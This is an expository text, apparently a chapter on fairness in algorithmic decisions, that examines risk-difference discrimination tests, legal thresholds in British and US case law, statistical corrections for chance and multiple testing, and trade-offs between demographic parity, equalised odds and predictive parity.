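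### Direction and moral weight

A measure can treat gaps in either direction as equally serious and still show which group is worse off. Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2023), in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, list these as separate desirable properties in a study of 11 measures for ranked lists, such as lists of job candidates. The measure should identify which group is at a disadvantage, and it should give the same penalty whichever group is ranked entirely below the other.

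Three measures that add up unsigned differences down the ranked list don't show which group is disadvantaged. A fourth measure, which compares pairs of candidates from different groups, does show this and still treats the groups equally. It is 1 if every protected candidate ranks above every unprotected one and −1 in the opposite case. The reason for using unsigned measures is mostly technical. Training a system to be fair requires a measure whose best value is its minimum or maximum, but the best value of a signed gap is zero, in the middle of its range.

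Taking the absolute value of the RD doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender, 100 of them from a protected minority, and the lender accepts 40. Proportional treatment would mean accepting four protected applicants. If the lender accepts none, the RD is 40/900 − 0 = 0.044, and it passes with τ at 0.05. If it accepts nine protected applicants, about twice the proportional number, and 31 others, the RD is 0.034 − 0.090 = −0.056, and it fails.

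This happens because the largest possible gap here is below τ. Schumacher and colleagues found a similar problem in most of the ranking measures. When the groups differed in size, a list that put the whole minority last usually scored as fairer than one that put the whole majority last. They advise caution in using these measures where a minority already faces discrimination.

### The dispute over symmetry

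The argument for counting both directions starts from Dwork and colleagues' definition of fairness as treating similar individuals similarly. For any two people, the difference between their chances of each outcome must not exceed a measure of how different they are for the purpose of the decision. This measure is symmetric, so the rule applies whichever of the two does worse. If only major and test score matter for admission, a man and a woman who match on both must have the same chance of getting in. All four gaps in the second admissions table break this rule, so high-scoring men and low-scoring women have the same complaint.

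*Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Charpentier, Hu and Ratz, 2023) summarises two moral claims that opponents of affirmative action commonly make. The first is that groups have no moral status of their own, so society should compensate individuals only for harms they themselves suffered. The second is that society should distribute goods by merit. Someone who accepts both claims will see no reason to judge a gap against men more leniently than one against women.

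The opposing argument is that groups are protected because they were historically disadvantaged. On this view, a gap against an excluded group adds to many similar losses, while a gap against the other group may be isolated or part of a remedy. Charpentier and colleagues describe the argument that justice requires people to reduce present discrimination by the best morally permissible means, and that affirmative action is such a means. They quote Justice Harry Blackmun of the US Supreme Court, who wrote in 1978 that "in order to get beyond racism, we must first take account of race." Chief Justice John Roberts disagreed in 2007, arguing that the way to end racial discrimination is to stop discriminating by race.

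The principle of treating similar people similarly doesn't settle this dispute, because people can disagree about who is similar. Dwork and colleagues give the example of colleges that add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. If the added points correct for poorer schooling, a student with a lower raw score may be just as able as one with a higher score, and giving both the same chance of admission treats similar people similarly. An analyst who compared applicants by raw score would count the same policy as reverse discrimination. Dwork and colleagues also describe a method for "fair affirmative action", which equalises the groups' overall rates while treating similar individuals as similarly as possible.

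The two-sided test ignores which group is labelled as protected, but one of the correction methods that Zhang and colleagues propose depends on that label. It changes only the protected group's decisions, until no gap exceeds τ. If women were the protected group in the second admissions table, the method would reject 30 high-scoring women who had been admitted and admit about five more low-scoring women. An audit meant to protect women could therefore leave them with about 25 fewer places. If men were the protected group, the method would instead admit ten more high-scoring men and reject two low-scoring men who had been admitted.

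The case for symmetry is stronger for detecting a difference in treatment than for deciding what to do about it. Whether the university would have treated the same applicant differently as a man is a factual question. Historic disadvantage doesn't change the answer, though it may change how serious the difference is and whether the university can justify it. Whether the law treats the two directions alike is a separate question.

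In *B-Fair*, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend a symmetric version of their method for screening and a directional version for substantive audits of discrimination against minority areas. The method compares places with similar risks but different shares of minority residents. The symmetric version counts any large difference in outcomes between two such places, while the directional version counts a difference only if the place with more minority residents does worse. They acknowledge that the directional version "incorporates a normative choice about harm direction".

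One analysis used the directional version to study car insurance in Chicago, with premiums that the news organisation ProPublica and the magazine *Consumer Reports* had collected for a standard safe driver. The score was 0.0040, above a threshold of 0.0037 obtained by shuffling the data. The corresponding premium gap was estimated at about 11–12% of the median premium. The directional score leaves out every pair in which the area with fewer minority residents paid more. Subtracting it from the symmetric score gives the size of those opposite differences. If an auditor publishes both scores, readers can check whether the pattern runs in one direction.

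Charpentier and colleagues report proposals to remove the symmetry from total variation, a standard distance between two groups' outcomes, because one group is favoured and the other disfavoured. Total variation is the largest value of |p(A) − q(A)|, where A is any set of outcomes and p and q are the groups' probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, it equals |RD|. The asymmetric formula they give only deletes the absolute-value signs, which doesn't change the result. If the difference in acceptance rates is −0.10, the difference in refusal rates is 0.10, so the maximum is still 0.10. To make the measure directional, the analyst has to fix A as acceptance, which gives the signed RD.

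Another option is to keep both limits but set them at different levels, for example 0.05 for gaps against the protected group and 0.10 for gaps against the other group. Zhang and colleagues write the two-sided test as two limits, which mathematically need not be equal. Unequal limits would at least make the moral judgement explicit, though whoever sets them would have to defend the numbers.

### Reporting the sign with the size

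An analyst can use the absolute value to choose which subpopulations to examine and still publish the signed gaps. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026), a paper on decision systems built from several language models, makes the signs easy to read by defining the gap so that a positive value always means the comparison group is worse off, whether the outcome counted is favourable or not.

A summary should also separate the two directions. Here are the three main examples in that form, with τ at 0.05 and women as the protected group:

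| | Second admissions table | Adult | Dutch census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpopulations | 4 | 376 | 12 |
| Gaps at or beyond τ against women | 2 | 90 | 12 |
| Gaps at or beyond τ against men | 2 | 49 | 0 |
| Largest gap against women | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.435 |
| Largest gap against men | −0.10 | −0.85 | none |
| Average signed gap | −0.002 | 0.004 | 0.222 |
| Average absolute gap | 0.071 | at most 0.13 | 0.222 |

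(The limit for Adult follows from the mean and standard deviation, because an average absolute gap can't exceed the square root of the average squared gap.)

A report should give the number of people in each subpopulation beside its gap, so that readers can tell a difference affecting hundreds of applicants from one affecting five. When there are more than two groups, such as the Black men, white men, Black women and white women in an example from *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), the report also needs to give the rate for every group, because the gap between the highest and lowest rates doesn't show which groups did worse.

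## Setting a threshold and allowing for chance

With τ at 0.05, 139 of the gaps in the Adult data count as evidence of discrimination. A higher threshold would lower that number, so the choice of τ needs a reason. Zhang and colleagues say that τ depends on the law and that Britain's 1975 sex discrimination legislation sets a difference of 5%, but the legislation contains no such figure.

### British law and the 5% figure

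The *Sex Discrimination Act 1975* covered both direct and indirect discrimination against women. Its definition of direct discrimination, the kind that Zhang and colleagues test for, did not mention statistics. Its definition of indirect discrimination depended on whether a "considerably smaller" proportion of women than of men could meet a requirement, but gave no percentage. The Act fit Zhang and colleagues' method better in requiring comparisons between people whose relevant circumstances were the same or "not materially different", and in protecting men in the same way as women.

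The nearest thing to a 5% rule is a remark by a judge in *London Underground v Edwards*. The Independent's *New roster created discrimination on sex ground* (1998) reports the facts. Susan Edwards, a train operator with sole care of a young child, could not work a new shift system. All 2,023 male operators could, and so could 20 of the 21 women, or 95.2%. Lord Justice Potter thought that a difference of "no more than 5% or thereabouts" would probably lead a tribunal to reject a claim, but not in every case. The Court of Appeal then upheld Edwards's claim, although the gap was only 4.8 points. Another of the judges pointed out that Parliament could have specified a difference and had chosen not to. (The newspaper prints "unlikely" where the judgment has "likely", which reverses the meaning of Potter's remark.)

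The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Chief Constable of Avon & Somerset Constabulary v. Chew* (2001) quotes these passages and reviews several other cases. In *Chew*, a police force required part-time officers to follow their department's shift pattern. The first tribunal found that 10 of 435 women and 1 of 2,581 men could not comply. It accepted this gap of about two percentage points as sufficient, and the force appealed.

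The most thorough discussion is in the House of Lords' *Secretary of State For Employment, Ex Parte Seymour Smith and Another* (2000). Two women challenged a rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. When the government introduced the rule in 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women qualified. The House of Lords asked the European Court of Justice how large a gap had to be to count as indirect discrimination. The claimants argued for anything more than a minimal difference, the British government for a "markedly different impact", and the European Commission for statistical significance. The court kept its existing test, which was whether a "considerably smaller" percentage of women than men qualified, and said that the 1985 figures did not appear to meet it. It added that a lesser gap could be enough if it was "persistent and relatively constant" over a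 long period.

The gap was between 7.1 and 8.8 percentage points in every year from 1985 to 1991, the year the women lost their jobs. Lord Nicholls called the figures "borderline country". The House of Lords decided by three to two that the rule's impact on women was considerable, but the women lost their case because the government had justified the rule. Lord Slynn, in the minority, thought it odd to find discrimination in 1991 but not in 1985, when the proportion of women who qualified was further from that of men.

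| Case | Higher rate | Lower rate | Gap in points | "Considerably smaller"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chew*, first tribunal | 99.96% | 97.70% | 2.3 | yes |
| *Lea* (1990) | 99.4% | 95.3% | 4.1 | yes |
| *Edwards* (1998) | 100% | 95.2% | 4.8 | yes |
| *Black* (1995) | 97% | 89.5% | 7.5 | no |
| *Seymour-Smith*, 1985 only | 77.4% | 68.9% | 8.5 | apparently not |
| *Seymour-Smith*, 1985–1991 | 72.0–77.4% | 63.8–68.9% | 7.1–8.8 | yes, by 3 to 2 |

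No single value of τ fits these decisions, because three claims with gaps under 5 points succeeded and one with a gap of 7.5 points failed. The judges also considered how long a gap had lasted and how reliable the figures were. Wachter and colleagues report that the European Court of Human Rights has lowered its threshold when the people affected belong to a minority.

Since 2005, the test in British employment law has instead been whether a rule puts women "at a particular disadvantage". *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019) found no four-fifths rule in the UK and apparently no fixed statistical test in either statute or case law. A τ of 0.05 is therefore a convention among researchers. The 1975 Act does not justify using it, though an analyst may have other good reasons to do so.

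### Two American rules

One numerical rule in the United States is the four-fifths rule, an 80% limit on the selection ratio that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission adopted in 1978. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) object to computer scientists turning the rule into a general definition of illegality. They say that regulators with limited resources use it in employment matters, while courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance. A ratio below 80% is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact.

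The second rule comes from *Castaneda v. Partida*, a Supreme Court case of 1977 about the selection of jurors. The analyst compares the number of people selected from the protected group with the number to expect from random selection, and expresses the shortfall in standard deviations:

shortfall = (m × c − b) / √( m × c × (1 − c) )

Here m is the number of people selected, c is the protected group's share of the pool, and b is the number selected from that group. Romei and Ruggieri set the limit at three standard deviations, though the court wrote of two or three.

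| | Protected group selected | Unprotected group selected | RD | Selection ratio | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 4,500 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.90 (passes) | 5.1 (fails) |
| Small employer | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.60 (fails) | 0.7 (passes) |
| Example lender | 60 of 200 | 150 of 300 | 0.20 | 0.60 (fails) | 3.4 (fails) |

The four-fifths rule tests how large a disparity is, while the Castaneda rule tests whether it could easily have arisen by chance. The large employer's gap is modest but almost certainly not due to chance. The small employer's gap is four times as large, but hiring one more protected applicant would have halved it. Even a trivial difference fails the Castaneda rule if there are enough applicants, and hardly any difference fails it if there are very few.

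The Castaneda formula treats each selection as an independent draw from a very large pool, which is reasonable for jurors chosen from a county's population. The example lender accepted 42% of its applicants, so the formula overstates how much the result would vary by chance. When the calculation accounts for the limited pool, the lender's shortfall is 4.4 standard deviations.

### What a decision is worth

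Thresholds for rates don't account for how much people lose from a negative decision. If a hospital offers an operation that adds ten years to a patient's life and the RD is 0.02, the average loss for each patient in the protected group is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. If a shop offers a loyalty card worth £50 and the RD is 0.20, the average loss is £10. With τ at 0.05, only the shop exceeds the threshold.

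The average also understates what happens to individuals, because two patients in every hundred lose the full ten years and the rest lose nothing. An analyst who accepts this argument should set τ separately for each kind of decision, by dividing a tolerable average loss by the value of the positive decision. But people disagree about these values, and the same refusal may harm a poor applicant more than a rich one. Using one threshold for all decisions avoids these disputes only by treating all positive decisions as equally valuable.

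### A confidence interval for the gap

A lender's files may contain every decision it ever made, so it can seem strange to treat them as a sample. But the analyst wants to know whether the lender's way of deciding favours one group, and a neutral procedure will still give the groups somewhat different rates in any given year. A confidence interval shows the range of underlying differences that are reasonably compatible with the records. The simplest is the Wald interval:

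RD ± 1.96 × √( p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ )

The unprotected group has n₀ members and acceptance rate p₀, and the protected group has n₁ members and rate p₁. The factor 1.96 gives a 95% interval, meaning that about 95% of intervals computed in this way contain the true difference. For the example lender, with acceptance rates of 50% of 300 and 30% of 200:

0.20 ± 1.96 × √( 0.25/300 + 0.21/200 ) = 0.20 ± 0.085

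The interval runs from about 0.115 to 0.285, entirely above the 0.05 threshold, so chance is not a plausible reason for the lender's failure to meet it. With a tenth as many applicants and the same rates, the interval would run from −0.07 to 0.47, and the records would be compatible with no difference.

Many audits have too little data to show that a gap is small. Even if two groups of equal size both had acceptance rates of exactly 50%, each would need about 770 people for the whole interval to fit between −0.05 and 0.05. The 376 subpopulations in the Adult data average fewer than 175 people, counting both women and men. For most of them, an observed gap below τ is therefore weak evidence that the true gap is below τ.

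The Wald interval relies on an approximation that fails when counts are small or rates are close to 0 or 1. In *Edwards*, the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.14, which suggests that the difference could easily be chance. But only one of the 2,044 operators could not comply, and by an exact calculation, the probability that this person would be one of the 21 women was about 1% if sex had nothing to do with it. The court was also struck that none of the more than 2,000 men was affected. The 4.8-point estimate is still imprecise because it depends on a single person.

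The approximation fails for the worst subpopulation that Liu and colleagues found in the German credit data, which has five people and a gap of 1. Each rate is 0 or 1, so the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Romei and Ruggieri describe a simple correction, the plus-4 method, which adds about one imaginary person to each of the four counts before calculating a 95% interval. The interval then runs from about 0 to 1. Fisher's exact test, which uses no approximation, gives a 10% probability of a split this extreme if group membership played no part.

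Exact methods are slower to compute, but the difference hardly matters for a single table of four counts. Valid tests can also disagree, and Watkins and colleagues note that the court then has to choose between them on the facts of the case.

### Pooling the subpopulations

Several small subpopulations may each give an inconclusive result when together they contain strong evidence. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines them without mixing applicants who are not comparable. For women's admissions to a university, it works as follows:

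1. In each department, multiply the number of women who applied by the department's overall admission rate. This gives the number of women to expect if gender made no difference.
2. Subtract the expected number from the number of women admitted.
3. Add up these differences across departments.
4. Divide the total by its standard deviation under chance alone. The square of each department's standard deviation is n₀n₁a(n − a) / (n²(n − 1)), where n is the number of applicants and a the number admitted. Add these squares and take the square root.

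For the six Berkeley departments combined, women received about 155 fewer places than the overall admission rate would predict, a shortfall of 9.6 standard deviations. The Mantel–Haenszel calculation instead shows that they received about 15 more places than expected, a difference of 1.2 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce.

The method also gives a pooled risk difference:

pooled RD = Σ w × RD(z) / Σ w, with w = n₀n₁/n

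The weight w is largest where both groups have many members, because those subpopulations give the most precise comparisons. For Berkeley, the pooled RD is −0.018, half the size of the unexplained difference of −0.036 calculated earlier from the same data. Most of the change comes from department A, which has less weight here because only 108 women applied to it.

Gaps in opposite directions also cancel in the pooled test, so it shows only a general tendency. Department A admitted about 19 more women than expected, a difference of more than four standard deviations, but small shortfalls in other departments offset part of it.

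### Absolute gaps in small subpopulations

Taking absolute values makes the problem of chance worse. Suppose a subpopulation has 25 women and 25 men, and the university admits each applicant with a probability of 50%, regardless of gender. The signed RD is zero on average, but the absolute RD averages 0.11, more than twice the usual threshold of 0.05, and it exceeds that threshold in 67% of samples. The RD can only be a multiple of 0.04, so the subpopulation passes only if the numbers of women and men admitted differ by at most one.

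With ten such subpopulations, a perfectly fair university would pass the two-sided test in all of them about once in 70,000 attempts. The expected absolute gap shrinks with the square root of the group size, from 0.06 with 100 people in each group to 0.01 with 2,500. Dividing the applicants more finely therefore raises the average absolute gap even if the university treats everyone alike. Anyone comparing two audits needs to know whether one used smaller subpopulations.

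A standard correction subtracts the variance due to chance from the average squared observed gap. The average squared observed gap is roughly the average squared true gap plus this variance, which the analyst can estimate from the data. In the example, chance contributes 0.02. If the true gap were 0.10 in every subpopulation, the average squared observed gap would be about 0.03. Subtracting 0.02 leaves 0.01, whose square root is the correct 0.10. Using n₀ − 1 and n₁ − 1 in place of n₀ and n₁ in the Wald formula for the variance estimate avoids a remaining bias. Medical statisticians use a similar subtraction when they combine trials, to separate real differences between the trials from chance ones.

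Economists who study segregation in small workplaces have the same problem, since even random hiring leaves some firms with mostly women and others with mostly men. They compare measured segregation with the amount random hiring would produce. For admissions, the analyst can shuffle the gender labels within each subpopulation many times and compute the average absolute gap after each shuffle. The observed average is evidence of unequal treatment only to the extent that it exceeds the shuffled averages. Both corrections apply to the average, so neither identifies which individual gaps reflect more than chance.

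### Testing hundreds of subpopulations

An analyst who wants to identify individual cases can test each subpopulation for a significant difference, but running many tests produces false alarms. If a decision-maker treated both groups identically in 376 subpopulations, a test at the 5% level would wrongly find a difference in about 19 of them. Even a threshold of three standard deviations would produce about one false alarm.

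The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 376 tests, a result counts only if its p-value is below 0.00013, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. But the tests then miss much real discrimination. In a subpopulation with 25 people in each group and rates near 50%, only a gap above about 0.54 would count. A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the reported results. This suits an investigator who will examine each reported case further and can accept that a few will turn out to be false alarms.

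Both corrections work only if they count every comparison the analyst made, even when the analyst searched thousands of subpopulations and reports only the interesting results. It is better still to choose the subpopulations using one half of the records and test them on the other half.

### The relaxed criterion

Zhang and colleagues recognise that a few gaps may exceed τ just because the subpopulations are small, so they propose a second criterion, α-non-discrimination. They treat the gaps in a block set's subpopulations as values of a random variable and require the probability that a gap lies between −τ and τ to be at least α. If α is 0.9, for example, up to a tenth of the distribution may lie outside this range.

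They do not know the shape of this distribution, so they use Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any shape. It gives a minimum for the probability from the mean gap μ and the standard deviation σ:

probability that |RD| < τ ≥ 1 − (σ² + μ²)/τ²

The data pass if the right-hand side is at least α. As with the original criterion, the analyst has to check only the subpopulations defined by the decision's direct causes. Every other block set has the same mean gap and no larger variance, because its gaps are averages of the gaps in these subpopulations.

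For the Adult data, μ is 0.004 and σ is 0.129. With τ at 0.15, the formula gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.0167/0.0225, or 26%, so the true probability could be anything from 26% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues describe 26% as a small probability and conclude that the data fail even with a large τ and a small α, but a lower bound doesn't support that conclusion. With τ at 0.05, the bound is −5.7, which gives no information. Counting the gaps directly is more informative, and in 237 of the 376 subpopulations, or 63%, the gap lies within 0.05. This count weights every subpopulation equally, whereas the criterion weights them by size, so the weighted share may be higher or lower.

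The Dutch census shows how little one can learn from the bound. With τ at 0.30, the bound guarantees that 28% of the distribution lies within the limits, close to Adult's figure at 0.15. With τ at 0.05, it again guarantees nothing, yet nearly two thirds of Adult's gaps lie within 0.05 and none of the 12 Dutch gaps do. A high bound is enough to certify a dataset, but a dataset with a low bound may still pass.

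An advantage of the bound over a direct count is that, if sufficiently high, it rules out large gaps in every block set at once. A dataset may have large gaps in coarser subpopulations even when most of the finest ones pass.

The relaxed criterion also fails to allow for small samples, which is its main purpose. The variance σ² includes chance variation, which Zhang and colleagues do not subtract. With τ at 0.05 and α at 0.9, the data pass only if σ is below 0.016. A fair university that admitted half its applicants would need about 2,000 female and 2,000 male applicants in every subpopulation to get σ that low. Yet a university with enough applicants could discriminate severely in a small department and still pass, because the criterion does not distinguish a real gap from one due to chance. A confidence interval for each subpopulation, adjusted for the number of tests, distinguishes them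 directly.

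## Comparison with demographic parity and equalised odds

A decision-maker who makes mistakes about both groups at the same rates can still produce a gap too large to be chance. Suppose a lender accepts 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not, whichever group they belong to. Half of the unprotected applicants would repay, but only a quarter of the protected ones. The lender then accepts 50% of unprotected applicants and 35% of protected ones. The RD is 0.15, three times the usual threshold, although applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. Whether this is unfair depends on which people one compares, and the common fairness measures differ mainly in that choice.

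### What each measure holds fixed

| Measure | People compared | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | everyone in each group | RD = 0 |
| Conditional statistical parity | people with the same legitimate attributes | RD(z) = 0 for every z |
| Equal opportunity | the truly qualified | RD = 0 among them |
| Equalised odds | the truly qualified and, separately, the unqualified | RD = 0 in both sets |
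| Predictive parity | the people accepted | the same share of each group is qualified |

The first four requirements set a risk difference to zero. Conditional statistical parity does this within each major or test score group, as in the earlier sections, provided that the attributes are explanatory. Equalised odds conditions on the true outcome, such as whether the applicant would repay, instead of the major. The acceptance rate among qualified people is the true positive rate (TPR), and the rate among unqualified people is the false positive rate (FPR).

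Predictive parity conditions on the decision and requires accepted applicants in each group to be equally likely to repay. Of every 1,000 unprotected applicants, the example lender accepts 500, of whom 400 (80%) would repay. Of every 1,000 protected applicants, it accepts 350, of whom 200 (57%) would repay. The lender therefore fails predictive parity, although it satisfies equalised odds.

The names of these measures can be misleading. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists 20 measures, and the one called "disparate treatment" is only the absolute value of the extended difference, which is calculated without holding any other variables fixed.

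### Why equal error rates leave a gap

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, start from the fact that a group's acceptance rate is a weighted average of its TPR and FPR. If b is the group's base rate, here the share who would repay, then

acceptance rate = b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR

When both groups have the same TPR and FPR, subtracting the protected group's rate from the unprotected group's gives

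RD = (TPR − FPR) × (b₀ − b₁)

For the lender, this is (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.50 − 0.25) = 0.15. Under equalised odds, the RD is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR = FPR, meaning qualified people have no better chance than unqualified ones.

Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that selects mortgage applications for closer examination. There are 6,000 applicants with long careers, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 young applicants, a tenth of whom would. Each cell below gives the figure for applicants with long careers first, then the figure for young applicants.

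| Selection method | Repayers selected | Non-repayers selected | All selected | RD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 0 |
| B | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 43%, 34% | 0.09 |
| C | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% | 30%, 30% | 0 |

Method A satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds, but is no more useful to the bank than drawing lots. Method B is more useful and satisfies equalised odds, but it selects young and experienced applicants at different rates. Method C equalises these rates by selecting young non-repayers more than twice as often as experienced non-repayers. Only 23% of the young applicants it selects would repay, compared with 78% of the experienced ones.

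If the groups' error rates differ, the RD has three parts:

RD = (average TPR − average FPR) × (b₀ − b₁) + b̄ × (TPR₀ − TPR₁) + (1 − b̄) × (FPR₀ − FPR₁)

The averages, including the average base rate b̄, give both groups equal weight. The three-part split is the earlier division into explained and unexplained differences, with true qualification as the explanatory attribute. Equalised odds requires the second and third parts to be zero, while demographic parity requires only that the three parts add up to zero. Method C satisfies demographic parity because a base-rate effect of 0.12 cancels an error-rate effect of −0.12.

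### Attributes known now and outcomes known later

A lender can see an applicant's income but not whether she will repay. It can therefore satisfy conditional statistical parity by treating people with the same recorded attributes alike, and still have unequal error rates. With one cut-off for everyone, the group with the lower base rate often has a smaller share of its qualified members above the cut-off.

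The lender can create disparate treatment by enforcing equalised odds. To equalise the error rates, it would usually have to set different cut-offs for the two groups. Applicants with the same score could then get different decisions because of their group, and the conditional risk difference would no longer be zero.

Conditional statistical parity has the opposite weakness when the attribute it conditions on is part of the discrimination, as with the biased promotions described earlier. *Classification*, another chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook, describes an employer who demands more education than a job needs because fewer members of one group have it. Suppose 60% of capable unprotected applicants and 30% of capable protected ones have a degree, and the employer hires exactly those people. There is no gap in hiring rates among applicants with the same education and ability,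 but the gap among all capable applicants is 0.30, so the employer fails equal opportunity.

### The impossibility results

In 2016, a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend, drew attention to conflicts between fairness measures. Critics showed that its errors were worse for Black defendants, while defenders replied that a given score meant the same probability of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score generally cannot satisfy both sides. A score is calibrated in each group if, for example, 30% of the people in each group who are given a score of 0.3 have the predicted outcome. A calibrated score can also have the same average in each group, among people with the same true outcome, only if prediction is perfect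 or the groups' base rates are equal.

The theorem does not concern demographic parity, which Kleinberg and colleagues treat as a separate requirement. Perfect prediction does not reduce the RD to zero when base rates differ. A lender that accepted exactly the people who would repay would have an RD equal to the difference in base rates, which is 0.25 in the opening example.

That lender could satisfy each measure separately by changing only how it treats protected applicants. Among unprotected applicants, it still accepts 80% of those who are qualified and 20% of those who are not. It therefore accepts half of that group, and 80% of those it accepts would repay.

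| Measure satisfied | Qualified protected applicants accepted | Unqualified protected applicants accepted | Protected acceptance rate | Accepted protected applicants who are qualified | RD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds | 80% | 20% | 35% | 57% | 0.15 |
| Demographic parity | 80% | 40% | 50% | 40% | 0 |
| Predictive parity | 80% | 7% | 25% | 80% | 0.25 |
| Predictive parity, also among the refused | 27% | 2% | 8% | 80% | 0.42 |

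The first three policies satisfy equal opportunity, so equal opportunity by itself says little about the size of the RD. The last policy meets a stricter version of predictive parity, under which the people refused must also be equally qualified in both groups. A fifth of the unprotected applicants whom the lender refuses would have repaid. To reach the same share among protected applicants, it has to refuse most of the qualified ones. The general relation is

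RD = (b₀ − b₁) / (share qualified among the accepted − share qualified among the refused)

which gives 0.25/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.42. Equal error rates shrink the difference in base rates, whereas strict predictive parity enlarges it.

The conflict is less severe if small gaps are acceptable. With a TPR of 0.8, an FPR of 0.2 and τ at 0.05, the lender can satisfy equalised odds and pass the two-sided test if the base rates differ by less than 8.3 percentage points. *Classification* points out that the conflict can also disappear when there are more than two true outcomes. Suppose a lender accepts 20% of weak applicants, 50% of average ones and 80% of strong ones. If one group consists entirely of average applicants and the other is half weak and half strong, the lender accepts 50% of each group.

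*Classification* also compares the measures on real credit scores, using Federal Reserve data on 174,047 Americans and assuming that a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns. Equal acceptance rates gave Black borrowers a false positive rate more than three times that of Asian borrowers. When the lender chose a cut-off for each group to maximise profit, the true positive rate for Asian borrowers was twice that for Black borrowers. A single cut-off for everyone was more profitable than equal error rates, which were more profitable than equal acceptance rates.

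Some critics object to equalised odds because even the most accurate predictor usually has unequal error rates when base rates differ, so equalising those rates makes predictions worse for some people. One reply is that error rates show who is harmed by mistakes. A lender that has to publish them also has a reason to collect better data on the group for which it predicts badly.

### Missing and biased outcomes

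An auditor can compute the RD from decisions alone, but needs true outcomes to test equalised odds. Often these exist only for people the decision-maker accepted, a problem known as selective labels. The example lender knows that 200 of the 350 protected applicants it accepted repaid, but not how many of the other 650 would have. If 50 would have, the lender accepted 80% of qualified protected applicants, the same as for the unprotected group. If 200 would have, it accepted only 50%. The lender's records are the same in both cases. The auditor can still use them to compare the two groups' repayment rates among accepted applicants, which is enough to test predictive parity.

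Bargh and colleagues describe a similar problem in Dutch checks on student grants, where being selected for a check is the undesirable outcome. Auditors compared each group's share of the students selected with its share of all students. This comparison is equivalent to demographic parity, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights requires it when authorities use profiling to choose whom to investigate. Bargh and colleagues recommend examining the base rates before relying on the comparison. Auditors could estimate those rates from a random sample of checks, but not from records of targeted checks.

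Biased outcomes are harder to notice than missing ones. Suppose half of each group is truly qualified, but past managers rated half of the qualified protected applicants as unqualified. The recorded base rate is then 25% for the protected group and 50% for the other. A model that reproduces these ratings exactly has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of zero for both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds while rejecting half of the qualified protected applicants. The RD of 0.25 at least shows a gap to investigate. Yu, Xi and Shetty warn in *Differential Parity* that equalised odds may miss inherited bias for this reason.

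Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, found evidence of the problem in data from a large audit study of age discrimination in hiring. In an audit study, researchers send employers applications that are comparable except for a characteristic such as age, so differences in the responses are good evidence of discrimination. They tested the common correction of resampling the training records until the groups have equal base rates. By the usual measures this sometimes seemed to produce parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when measured properly. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that correcting the test data for biased labels reversed the direction of the measured discrimination in some conditions.

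Yu and colleagues suggest comparing two sets of decisions when there is no agreed correct answer. If one recruiter rates women one point higher than a colleague does and men two points lower, the first recruiter favours women by three points relative to the second. For yes-or-no decisions on the same applicants, the corresponding figure is the difference between the two decision-makers' RDs. It shows that the decision-makers treat the groups differently, but not which of them is biased.

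### Assumptions about the groups

The choice between demographic parity and equalised odds often depends on why one thinks the recorded base rates differ. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, distinguish the quality that matters, such as whether a defendant reoffends, from what the records contain, such as whether the police rearrest the defendant. They consider two assumptions, both from earlier work by Friedler and colleagues:

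- "We're All Equal": the groups do not differ in the true quality, so any recorded difference comes from biased or faulty records.
- "What You See Is What You Get": the records are accurate.

Yeom and Tschantz object to disparity amplification, where the gap in a model's decisions is larger than the true gap between the groups. If the groups are truly equal, only demographic parity prevents this. If the records are accurate, equalised odds also prevents it, because the RD then equals the difference in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR, which can't exceed 1. If the records are biased, a model may satisfy equalised odds and still amplify the true gap.

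Predictive parity sets no upper limit on the RD under either assumption. Calibrated scores can also produce extreme gaps once a decision-maker applies a cut-off. In a version of Yeom and Tschantz's example, half of each group is qualified. Everyone in the first group gets a score of 0.50, and 98% of the second group gets 0.51. These scores are calibrated, but a cut-off between them accepts 98% of the second group and nobody from the first.

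Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, so Yeom and Tschantz propose a compromise in which a fraction α of the recorded difference is real. The absolute RD should then be at most α times the difference in recorded base rates. If 40% of the opening example's 25-point difference were real, the limit would be 0.10, and the lender's RD of 0.15 would exceed it. The test makes explicit any disagreement about how much of the difference is real, but α can't be determined from the decision records.

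Demographic parity also limits accuracy when the groups' true base rates differ. If the rates are 50% and 25%, a decision-maker who satisfies it can be right about at most 87.5% of people, averaged over the two groups. One may still accept this limit for reasons that do not depend on equal qualifications, for example if every group has an equal claim to public housing.

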